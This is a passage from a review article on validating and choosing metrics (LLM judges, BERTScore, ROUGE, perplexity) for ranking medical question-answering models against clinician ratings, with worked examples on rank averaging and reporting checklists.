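| Hijazi and colleagues | Biomedical research | One team's systems, about 100 answers per round | BioASQ's human judges | Precision, recall, repetition and readability | Answers | Spearman: GPT-3.5 judge 0.26, BERTScore 0.26, ROUGE-2 0.24 |

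Numbers in different rows can't be compared directly because the rows use different coefficients. None of the six studies tested a likelihood score, so they can't show whether clinicians would prefer the perplexity ranking or the judge's ranking on CareQA-Open.

### Where judges lead

The rare-disease study provides some of the clearest evidence that LLM judges agree with clinicians better than overlap and embedding metrics do. Three specialists scored 175 answers from seven models for accuracy, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-4's answers averaged 4.77, so Zhao and colleagues used those as the references and tested the metrics on the remaining 150. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the best judges, with correlations of 0.758 and 0.727 with the specialists' scores. Four open judges had correlations between 0.506 and 0.608, still higher than those of every overlap and embedding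 metric.

The evidence is less clear for ranking models. The GPT-4o judge ranked the six models in the same order as the specialists, and the GPT-4 judge reversed one pair. A new calculation from the published averages gives BERTScore a Kendall's tau of about 0.60, the same as the open judge Gemma 3. With six models, tau must be at least 0.87 to be distinguishable from chance, and three of the six judges reach that level.

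Even the best judge, GPT-4, was less reliable for sorting good answers from bad. Its correlation with the specialists fell to about 0.51 when the researchers grouped the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3). Some loss is inevitable when five grades become two, but the judge also gave high scores to some well-organised answers that were wrong about how a disease develops or is inherited.

In MORQA, the judges' lead is smaller and depends partly on which coefficient is used. The table shows two coefficients for the same English answers and expert ratings of overall quality.

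| Metric | Skin, tau | Skin, Spearman | General health, tau | General health, Spearman | Wounds, tau | Wounds, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judge | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Prometheus judge | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
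| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| BLEURT | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

By tau, a general-purpose judge agrees best with clinicians on all three sets. By Spearman's correlation, BERTScore comes first on the general health questions, and BLEURT ties with Gemini on the skin questions.

Ties probably explain the difference. The doctors who rated the skin and wound answers had only three grades, and so did the judges, while BERTScore almost never gives two answers the same score. Tau-b, the usual variant for tied data, is lower when a metric separates answers that the experts graded equally. If the experts used their three grades equally often, a BERTScore that never put a worse answer above a better one would have a tau-b of only 0.82 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. A judge with three grades could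 reach 1 on both.

The judges agree moderately with the experts by either coefficient. The three general-purpose judges matched the experts on which of two answers was better, or whether they tied, for 58% to 65% of pairs. On two of the three Chinese sets, where one medical graduate rated consistency with the reference answers, BERTScore did about as well as those judges. Yim and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers were shorter.

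Prometheus did much worse than the other judges, and Arias-Duart and colleagues used a version of it as their only judge. A developer who relied on that judge to settle the conflict on CareQA-Open would be relying on one of the weaker judges that researchers have compared with doctors.

Which judge agrees best with the dermatologists also depends on the quality being rated. On the skin questions, Prometheus had a tau of 0.23 with their ratings of completeness, slightly ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini, both at 0.22. For factual accuracy, Gemini had a tau of 0.39 and Prometheus 0.10.

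Older judges had no clear advantage. In the 2024 BioASQ study, GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt did no better on average than BERTScore, and it did worse on precision (0.37 against 0.49), the share of an answer's information that the reference contains. Further training on earlier human ratings raised GPT-3.5's average correlation from 0.26 to 0.43. GPT-4 reached 0.42 when it also received the trained model's scores and simple measures of repetition and readability. Hijazi and colleagues had ratings only for their own systems, so they couldn't test how well any metric ranked competing systems. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its results are weak evidence about current judges.

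### How much of the work does the reference do?

MedThink-Bench compares the same judge with and without a reference. Medical experts wrote the reasoning steps needed for each of 500 questions. With the reference, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, received a model's explanation and one expert step at a time, and decided whether the explanation supported that step. The score was the share of expert steps supported, so it measures completeness, much like the comprehensiveness score on MedLFQA.

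In the other version, GPT-4o-mini estimated for itself how many steps the question needed and how many the explanation contained. This made its scores far too high, with averages between 0.82 and 0.91 for all twelve models, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. The tau between its ranking of the models and the experts' ranking was 0.06. With the expert steps, tau was 0.88, meaning that about four of the 66 pairs of models were in reversed order. Overlap and embedding scores had taus between −0.39 and 0.

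Part of the 0.88 agreement may come from the study's design. Zhou, Xie and colleagues say in one passage that the experts decide for themselves which steps a question needs, and in another that they check whether the steps already written for the dataset appear in the explanation. If the second description is right, the experts and the judge filled in the same checklist, and the result mainly shows that GPT-4o-mini can follow a checklist.

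In MORQA, the GPT-4o judge also agreed less with clinicians when it had no reference answer. Its tau fell from 0.40 with one reference to 0.17 with none on the skin questions, and from 0.30 to 0.21 on the wound questions. Adding a second and third reference raised tau to 0.37 on the wound questions but didn't raise it on the skin questions.

The GPT-4 judge in the rare-disease study fell less, from 0.758 to either 0.661 or 0.690 (the paper gives both figures). This may be because the references were GPT-4's own answers and so gave the judge little new information. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a much smaller judge, fell from 0.506 to 0.183.

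### The same metric with a different reference

Soni and Demner-Fushman's results are the best counterexample to the idea that embedding similarity can't rank medical answers. Each of their 100 cases combined a real question from a public health forum with a matching excerpt from a hospital record and an answer written by a clinician. The 28 systems answered in at most 75 words and cited sentences from the record. Three medical students rated each answer on three qualities:

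- whether it answered the question, fully, partly or not at all
- whether it used the evidence in the record, ignored it or contradicted it
- whether it added suitable general medical knowledge, added none or added something incorrect

The researchers scored the systems' answers against two kinds of reference. The first was the clinician's answer. The second, for cases where no clinician has written an answer, was the question plus the sentences that experts had marked as essential in the record. The table gives the tau between each metric's ranking and the students' ranking. Each range covers two ways of combining the students' ratings, a simple sum and a statistical model that gives more weight to raters who seem reliable.

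| Metric | Reference | Answers the question | Uses the record | Uses general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 | not stated | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | Clinician's answer | 0.41 to 0.44 | not stated | not stated |
| AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.34 to 0.39 | not stated | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| SARI | Record | −0.43 to −0.40 | 0.55 to 0.66 | −0.45 to −0.18 |
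| BLEU | Record | −0.39 to −0.38 | 0.31 to 0.44 | not stated |

AlignScore estimates whether one text supports another, and SARI is an overlap score designed for simplified text. With 28 systems, a tau more than about 0.26 from zero is unlikely to arise by chance, so BERTScore's agreement and SARI's disagreement on the first quality both look real.

BERTScore tended to rank systems as the students did on answering the question when it compared outputs with the clinicians' answers, but its correlation with the same ratings was negative when it compared them with the record. The students' comments suggest that this happened because similarity to the record favors answers that restate it. Answers that rated badly on this quality mostly restated the record without addressing what the patient had asked. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient had really needed antibiotics. An answer that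 repeats the record's sentences about oxygen levels and a chest X-ray closely resembles the record, but it may never say that the antibiotics were for pneumonia.

For the second quality, copying from the record is an advantage, and SARI against the record was the best metric. It outperformed what Soni and Demner-Fushman call "factuality" metrics, which check whether an answer cites the right sentences. The best of those had a tau of 0.33 to 0.39. A system can cite the right sentences and still make little use of them in its text.

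BERTScore probably had favourable conditions here. The 75-word limit applied to both the systems and the clinicians, which removed most of the length differences that distort similarity scores elsewhere, and the systems varied widely in quality. Even so, a tau of 0.56 means that BERTScore and the students ranked about 83 of the 378 pairs of systems in opposite order. The study didn't test a judge model, so it can't show that BERTScore would beat one.

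The three ratings don't measure factuality either. An answer "used the evidence" if the record supported at least one of its statements. On general knowledge, an answer with no errors and no added knowledge got 0, while one that added something suitable got 1.

### Did MedHELM's jury beat the clinicians?

MedHELM is a set of 37 tests covering tasks from diagnosis to billing. For the 13 that require free-text answers, three judge models each score an answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the software averages the nine scores. To validate this jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 outputs on the same scales. According to the 2026 paper, the jury's agreement with the clinicians (0.47) was higher than both the clinicians' average agreement with one another (0.43) and BERTScore's agreement with the clinicians (0.44).

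These differences are tiny for a sample of 56 outputs. An earlier version of the paper, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), has the same overall figures and adds 95% intervals of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury and 0.05 to 0.67 for BERTScore. It also gives results for each task: BERTScore was slightly ahead of the jury on the 25 patients' questions (0.67 against 0.63), and ROUGE-L was ahead of the jury on the 31 clinical notes (0.45 against 0.31). The jury came first only when the researchers combined the two tasks.

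The comparison with clinicians is also uneven. The researchers compared the jury with the average of at least two clinicians, but they compared each clinician with one other. An average is less noisy than a single rating, so it's easier to agree with. The earlier version gives the formula for the coefficient, and for two raters on the same scale it reduces to:

intraclass correlation = 2r / (1 + r)

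Here r is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. The jury's 0.47 therefore corresponds to an r of 0.31, and the clinicians' 0.43 to about 0.27. If any two clinicians correlate at 0.27, the expected correlation between one clinician and the average of two others is:

r × √(2 / (1 + r)) = 0.27 × √(2 / 1.27) = 0.34

Compared on equal terms, then, a typical clinician would probably have agreed with the other clinicians about as well as the jury did, or slightly better. The intervals are too wide to tell which.

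Bedi and colleagues also tried juries with different combinations of judges, and these agreed on the best and worst models on 12 of the 13 tests. But the 56 ratings are too few to show whether clinicians would rank the nine models the same way.

### How far do clinicians agree?

Human raters are a weak standard in some of these studies. Soni and Demner-Fushman measured agreement among the three students with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.347 for answering the question, where all three students chose the same label for 40% of answers. It was 0.222 for using the record, where they all agreed on 66%, and 0.159 for using general knowledge, where they all agreed on 45%.

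Kappa is low partly because most answers got the same label on the last two qualities. Partial credit also caused some of the disagreement. Counting "partially" as "yes" raised kappa for answering the question to 0.545, but reducing the general-knowledge labels to yes or no left kappa at 0.147. The raters were students, and experienced clinicians might have agreed more.

The three rare-disease specialists agreed with each other far more closely, with a single-rater intraclass correlation of 0.852. They rated one quality, in a narrow field they all knew well, and the answers ranged from excellent to poor.

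Precise questions also seem to increase agreement. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a study of clinical summaries, asked whether particular facts were present, and a single physician had a kappa of 0.67 with the majority of seven. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which covers patients' questions about surgery, a judge and physicians sorted answers into four defined categories and reached a kappa of 0.852. High agreement between a metric and clinicians may therefore depend as much on the question they were asked as on the metric.

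### What averaging repairs

A ranking can be reliable even when raters often disagree on single answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the 28 systems by how well they answered the question, first using one student's rating per answer and then using all three. The two rankings had a tau of 0.96. They share some ratings, which raises the figure a little, but most of the students' disagreements evidently cancelled out over 100 cases. But for general knowledge, where the students agreed least, two ways of combining the same ratings gave rankings with a tau of only 0.69.

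Averaging helps judges in the same way. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten models had a kappa of 0.81 with the physicians' majority vote on one system's summaries, well above any single judge's.

Averaging more ratings can't remove an error that all the raters share. Suppose model A deserves 80 points out of 100 and model B deserves 75, but every clinician gives B an extra 8 points for its reassuring tone. Each rating also has a random error of about 20 points. With 300 ratings per model, the random error in the average shrinks to about 1 point. B then leads by 83 to 80, and collecting more ratings would only make this wrong order look more certain.

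Language model judges also have tendencies in common. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open judges with experts on German hospital documents. When gpt-oss-120b, one of the judges closest to the experts, replaced the expert panel in choosing the better of two discharge summaries, the winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons (95% interval 27% to 58%). The experts preferred the human-written summary 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the judge.

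On accuracy, the judge overrated summaries of medical reports far more often than it underrated them, by a margin of 64% of items. These summaries aren't answers to questions, but the audit shows that a judge can have respectable agreement coefficients and still change many of the decisions people would base on its scores.

MORQA contains a similar reversal. For the wound questions, it scored one doctor's answer against the other doctors' answers, as if a model had written it. BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the GPT-4o judge all scored GPT-4o's answers higher than the doctors', in both languages. Human experts rated the doctors' answers higher, giving them 0.98 and GPT-4o's 0.86 in English and 0.66 in Chinese. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and the doctors' had two. GPT-4o's lead on BERTScore was also tiny, at less than 0.003.

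### Why shared preference isn't truth

The doctors may well have been right about the wound answers, but their agreement doesn't prove it. Clinicians who learned the same guidelines can share the same mistakes. Doctors once widely advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and later evidence showed that this raised the risk of sudden death. A panel of doctors from that time would have agreed closely and marked an answer wrong for recommending that babies sleep on their backs.

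The rare-disease specialists all helped lead centres that treat the same small group of conditions. Their high agreement shows that they apply a common standard. This agreement is good evidence of accuracy where the standard rests on solid research, but weaker evidence where little research exists, as is common with rare diseases. The same caution applies to FAITH's correlation with the ratings of British clinicians.

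MedThink-Bench offers a partial check, because its questions have official answers. The experts gave MedGemma-27B the highest average score for its explanations, at 0.76, but it answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the best accuracy, at 69%, but a lower score for its explanations. The experts were counting reasoning steps, so they weren't necessarily mistaken. An explanation can cover most of the steps and still end in the wrong diagnosis, and a brief explanation will cover fewer of them. But a metric that copied the experts' ranking would give first place to a model that got most of the questions wrong.

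## How should a metric be chosen and a ranking reported?

A metric can match clinicians well on one quality and badly on another, so nobody can pick the best one without first saying what the ranking is for. McKinney and colleagues recommend starting any healthcare evaluation this way. Researchers should write down the objective in advance, and whether they want to show a minimum level of performance, compare models with each other, or compare a model with a clinician. For choosing a metric, this leads to five steps:

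1. State the decision that the ranking will serve.
2. Name the quality that the decision depends on.
3. Plant known errors and harmless paraphrases in good answers, and drop any metric that can't tell them apart.
4. Compare the remaining metrics with clinicians on a sample of the models' real answers.
5. Fix the metric and its settings before calculating any ranking.

### Choosing a model for medication questions

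Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines without a pharmacist checking the replies first. A false instruction or a missing warning could harm a patient, so the pharmacy needs a model whose statements are true and whose answers include the essential safety information. Because tone and layout matter less, a judge score that averages them in would be a poor choice.

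The staff test the candidate metrics by altering answers they know to be good. One such answer might be: "Adults can take two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day. Do not take other medicines that contain paracetamol." An overdose of paracetamol, called acetaminophen in the US, can destroy the liver. The table shows the scores of five altered versions against the original. In the last two columns, each sentence counts as one claim, and the verifier is assumed to make no mistakes.

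| Altered version | ROUGE-L | Supported-claim share | Required statements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase: "The most an adult should have is 1 g, four times daily. Check that your other medicines are free of paracetamol." | 0.24 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong dose: "four 500 mg tablets" | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| Lost negation: "Take other medicines that contain paracetamol." | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
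| Omitted warning: first sentence only | 0.76 | 100% | 50% |
| Added falsehood: "It is safe with any amount of alcohol." | 0.84 | 67% | 100% |

ROUGE-L fails the test because it gives the harmless paraphrase the lowest score of the five. The supported-claim share misses only the omitted warning, and coverage misses only the added falsehood, so the pharmacy needs both metrics.

Real verifiers make mistakes, so the staff should repeat this test with many answers. A metric passes on an answer if it scores the harmless paraphrase above the harmful version, and a tie counts as a failure. The staff then calculate the pass rate for each type of error. The pass rate depends only on which version scores higher, so it allows a fair comparison between metrics with very different score ranges. Even a metric that catches 100 out of 100 planted dose errors could still miss up to about 3% of such errors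 in general, at 95% confidence.

A person also has to check the paraphrases. Arias-Duart and colleagues tried two language models as paraphrasers for their rewording test, inspected the results by hand, and judged Qwen2.5-72B's to be better. In a medication test, a pharmacist should do the checking, because a paraphrase that changed 1 g to 1 mg would invalidate the comparison.

Planted errors are more clear-cut than the mistakes models make by themselves, so the pharmacy also needs experts to mark a sample of the candidate models' real answers without knowing which model wrote each one. To rank the models, it mainly needs to know whether the metric is equally lenient towards all of them, which takes many answers to check. If the metric's pass-or-fail verdicts differ from the pharmacists' on 20% of answers, the pharmacy could estimate the difference in leniency between two models only to within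 about 12 percentage points with 100 answers per model, or about 6 with 400. A gap between models that is smaller than the relevant margin is weak evidence that one is better.

If the metric is a judge, McKinney and colleagues advise using the same judge throughout, preferably from a different family than the models it grades. They also suggest comparing how often the judge agrees with human raters against a baseline of how often the raters agree with each other. Li and colleagues list further safeguards, such as randomising the order of answers, controlling their length and repeating the judgement.

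The last step is to choose the metric before anyone sees the ranking. On CareQA-Open, Mixtral ranks first on six of the eleven metrics, Phi-3-medium on three, and Yi-1.5-9B and Mistral-7B on one each. A developer who chose the metric afterwards could present any of the four as the winner.

The metric's settings need to be specified too, especially how it treats refusals. Suppose model X answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, while model Y answers only 70 and gets 63 right. X leads by 80% to 63% if every question counts, but Y leads by 90% to 80% if only attempted questions do. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a developer could exploit this. The researchers changed only the standing instructions given to five models, making them more or less willing to refuse general-knowledge questions. For all five, the most cautious version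 got a smaller share of all the questions right than the least cautious one, but a larger share of those it attempted.

### Averaging the ranks

When several metrics pass these tests, or when nobody has tested any, averaging the models' ranks is tempting. Whether the average means much depends on how far the rankings agree. Kendall's W measures this for three or more rankings at once. For m rankings of n models, R is the sum of one model's ranks, and:

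S = sum over models of (R − m(n + 1)/2)²

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

The term m(n + 1)/2 is the average rank sum, so S is large when some models do well in every ranking and others do badly in every ranking. W is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if all the models have the same rank sum.

Unrelated rankings don't give a W of 0, however, because some models do well several times by luck. W is linked to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings:

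W = (1 + (m − 1) × average Spearman correlation) / m

If the rankings are unrelated, the average correlation is expected to be 0 and W to be 1/m, or 0.33 for three rankings.

The next table adds up the CareQA-Open ranks for word perplexity, the judge and ROUGE-L. The third column also includes ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. Places are in brackets.

| Model | Sum of three ranks | Sum of five ranks | Place by multiple-choice accuracy |
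|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 9 (1) | 17 (2) | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10 (2) | 16 (1) | 1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 18 (3=) | 29 (5) | 3 |
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | 18 (3=) | 32 (7) | 9 |
| BioMistral-MedMNX | 18 (3=) | 36 (8) | 11 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 19 (6) | 30 (6) | 10 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20 (7) | 22 (3) | 4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22 (8=) | 38 (9) | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 (8=) | 26 (4) | 12 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 (10) | 45 (10) | 5 |
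| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 (11) | 48 (11) | 6 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 27 (12) | 51 (12) | 7 |

For the three metrics, S is 349 and W is 12 × 349 / (9 × 1,716), or 0.27. This is slightly below the 0.33 expected from unrelated rankings and corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of −0.09. With three rankings of twelve models, W would have to reach about 0.60 to be distinguishable from chance.

Even so, the two models with the lowest rank sums are also the top two by multiple-choice accuracy. If rank sums were unrelated to accuracy, the chance of this would be 1 in 66. This result suggests that a model that does well on three such different metrics may really be better.

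But the match doesn't validate the average, because it is easy to notice after the fact and doesn't extend to the rest of the list. Among the other ten models alone, the tau between rank sum and accuracy is −0.07, and W is only 0.12. Validating the average would require clinicians to mark the free-text answers themselves.

Averaging also gives near-duplicate metrics extra weight. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L rank these models almost identically, so the five-metric sum mostly reflects word overlap. Mixtral rises from seventh to third, and Mistral-7B, which has the lowest accuracy of all, rises from joint eighth to fourth. W also increases to 0.41, enough to pass the usual test for agreement among five rankings, although the two added metrics contribute almost no new information. An average over all eleven metrics would be just as unbalanced, because seven of them measure overlap or similarity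 and only one is the judge's score.

Summing ranks can also make a ranking worse by combining a valid metric with invalid ones. Suppose one metric ranks the models perfectly, while two others are unrelated to quality and to each other. The summed ranks would have a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the true order, so the researchers would do better to use the first metric alone.

Averaging metrics helps if each is partly right and their errors are independent. The average of three such metrics, each correlating at 0.6 with quality, would correlate with quality at about 0.79. The three metrics would also correlate with each other at about 0.36, which gives a W of 0.57. The W of 0.27 on CareQA-Open gives no sign of a shared signal like this.

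Rank sums also depend on which other models are in the test. Phi-3-medium leads Llama-3.1-70B by one point. Adding two models that fell between them on ROUGE-L and below both on the other metrics would put Llama ahead, even though neither model's answers had changed.

### Keeping only the pairs that every metric agrees on

A more cautious approach is to say that one model beats another only if every chosen metric ranks it higher. This gives a partial ranking that leaves many pairs undecided. On CareQA-Open, perplexity, the judge and ROUGE-L all agree on 15 of the 66 pairs. Three unrelated rankings would agree on 16.5 pairs on average, since the second and third each have an even chance of matching the first on any given pair.

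Near-duplicate metrics do no harm here. Adding ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 leaves all 15 pairs in place, although it changed the order of the averaged ranks considerably. An invalid metric does more damage, because disagreement from one metric is enough to remove a pair. The judge and ROUGE-L agree on 36 pairs, and adding perplexity removes 21 of them. If perplexity is a poor guide to the quality that matters, the researchers have lost more than half of their conclusions without good reason.

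Agreement between all three metrics doesn't guarantee the right order either. In ten of the 15 pairs, Phi-3-medium or Llama-3.1-70B beats a model with lower multiple-choice accuracy. In the other five, JSL-MedLlama or BioMistral beats a model with higher accuracy. So when the two strongest models are excluded, every ranking the metrics agree on contradicts the accuracy scores. These two medical models may write better than they choose options, or the three metrics may share a bias, but the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

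The partial ranking is also of limited help to a buyer. It rules out five of the twelve models, because each does worse than some other model on all three metrics. The remaining seven include both Yi models, which come last by perplexity, and Mistral-7B, which comes last by the judge's scores.

### One metric or several?

The argument for a single validated metric is that a buyer has to choose one model and can't tell which from conflicting scores. Every additional metric also needs its own validation and gives researchers another chance to emphasise a flattering result. The argument against is that a metric is valid only for what its developers tested. The paracetamol example needed two claim checks because each missed an error that the other caught.

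Reporting several metrics separately makes such trade-offs visible and lets readers weigh them according to their own needs. It can also expose faulty runs, because a score far out of line with the others prompts someone to check it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that studies report harmful omissions and invented facts as well as accuracy.

The reply is that separate columns don't produce a decision, and readers can pick whichever suits them.

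A rule that combines the metrics, fixed in advance, meets most of both objections. The pharmacy could exclude any model that gives seriously false advice in more than 3% of its answers, then rank the rest by their coverage of required statements. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Answers with seriously false advice | Required statements covered |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 62% |
| Y | 2% | 74% |
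| Z | 9% | 81% |

Under this rule, the pharmacy would choose Y. Averaging the ranks would give no answer, because all three models have a rank sum of 4. The 3% limit has to come from clinical judgement, and with a 1% limit the pharmacy would have chosen X. The pharmacy should therefore publish both columns along with its rule, so that others can apply a different limit.

Another option is a single score with explicit weights. McKinney and colleagues describe the Tversky index, which penalises false additions and omissions separately:

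score = matched statements / (matched statements + a × false additions + b × omissions)

When b is 1, an answer with three of five required statements and nothing false scores 0.60. An answer with all five and one false addition scores 0.83 if a is 1, but 0.56 if a is 4. The weights determine which answer scores higher, so researchers have to justify them and fix them beforehand, as with the 3% limit.

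### What reporting guidelines require

TRIPOD-LLM is the reporting guideline that covers metrics in the most detail. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts to develop its checklist of 19 main items, published in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. Researchers who follow it should report how each metric relates to the model's intended task and, "where applicable", how well it correlates with human evaluation. They should also explain how they calculated the scores, describe any human assessors and their agreement, and report results on metrics they specified in advance.

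These items cover much of the procedure above, but a paper that only introduces a metric could follow the checklist without comparing the metric with human ratings. The item on correlation with human evaluation applies to studies that evaluate models. It doesn't apply to "LLM methods", the separate category in which Gallifant and colleagues put papers that propose new evaluation methods, though a paper can belong to both categories.

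The checklist also sets no minimum for the correlation and doesn't specify whether it should be measured on single answers or on the ranking of models. These omissions are partly deliberate. Gallifant and colleagues call the choice of metrics an open question and intend the checklist to make reporting transparent, not to prescribe evaluation methods.

MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower. In *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) list eight categories of information, covering matters such as the model's version, the prompts, randomness and overlap between test and training data. None concerns the choice or validation of a metric, but one item, how researchers combine repeated answers to the same question, directly affects scores. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of answering correctly each time, and researchers ask five times. Its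 expected score is 33% if they average the answers, 21% if they require a correct majority, and 87% if one correct answer is enough.

The newest of these checklists, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), has 44 items in six sections, one of which covers evaluating outputs. A panel of 54 experts agreed on the items over two rounds of voting. Like the other two, it is a guide to reporting a study, so completing it doesn't show that the researchers chose a suitable metric.

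McKinney and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose complementary assessments to suit the clinical decision instead of looking for one universal metric. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* includes inappropriate reassurance among the outcomes worth reporting. But neither this advice nor the items in TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM cover how to rank models when the assessments conflict.

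Researchers don't always follow existing guidance. Suh, Jeong and colleagues, in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology studies against MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM and found the reporting inadequate. The studies all appeared before the end of 2024, and Gallifant and colleagues published TRIPOD-LLM in January 2025, so the review can't show whether that checklist has improved reporting.

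When ranking medical answers, researchers could fill the gap by publishing details that these two checklists don't specifically require. The most useful are the metric's pass rate for each type of planted error, how leniently it scores each model compared with clinicians, and the rule for resolving conflicts, with the date they set it. They should also release every model's score on every question, so that readers can recalculate the ranking under another rule, or look for blank answers or extreme values if they suspect a faulty run.
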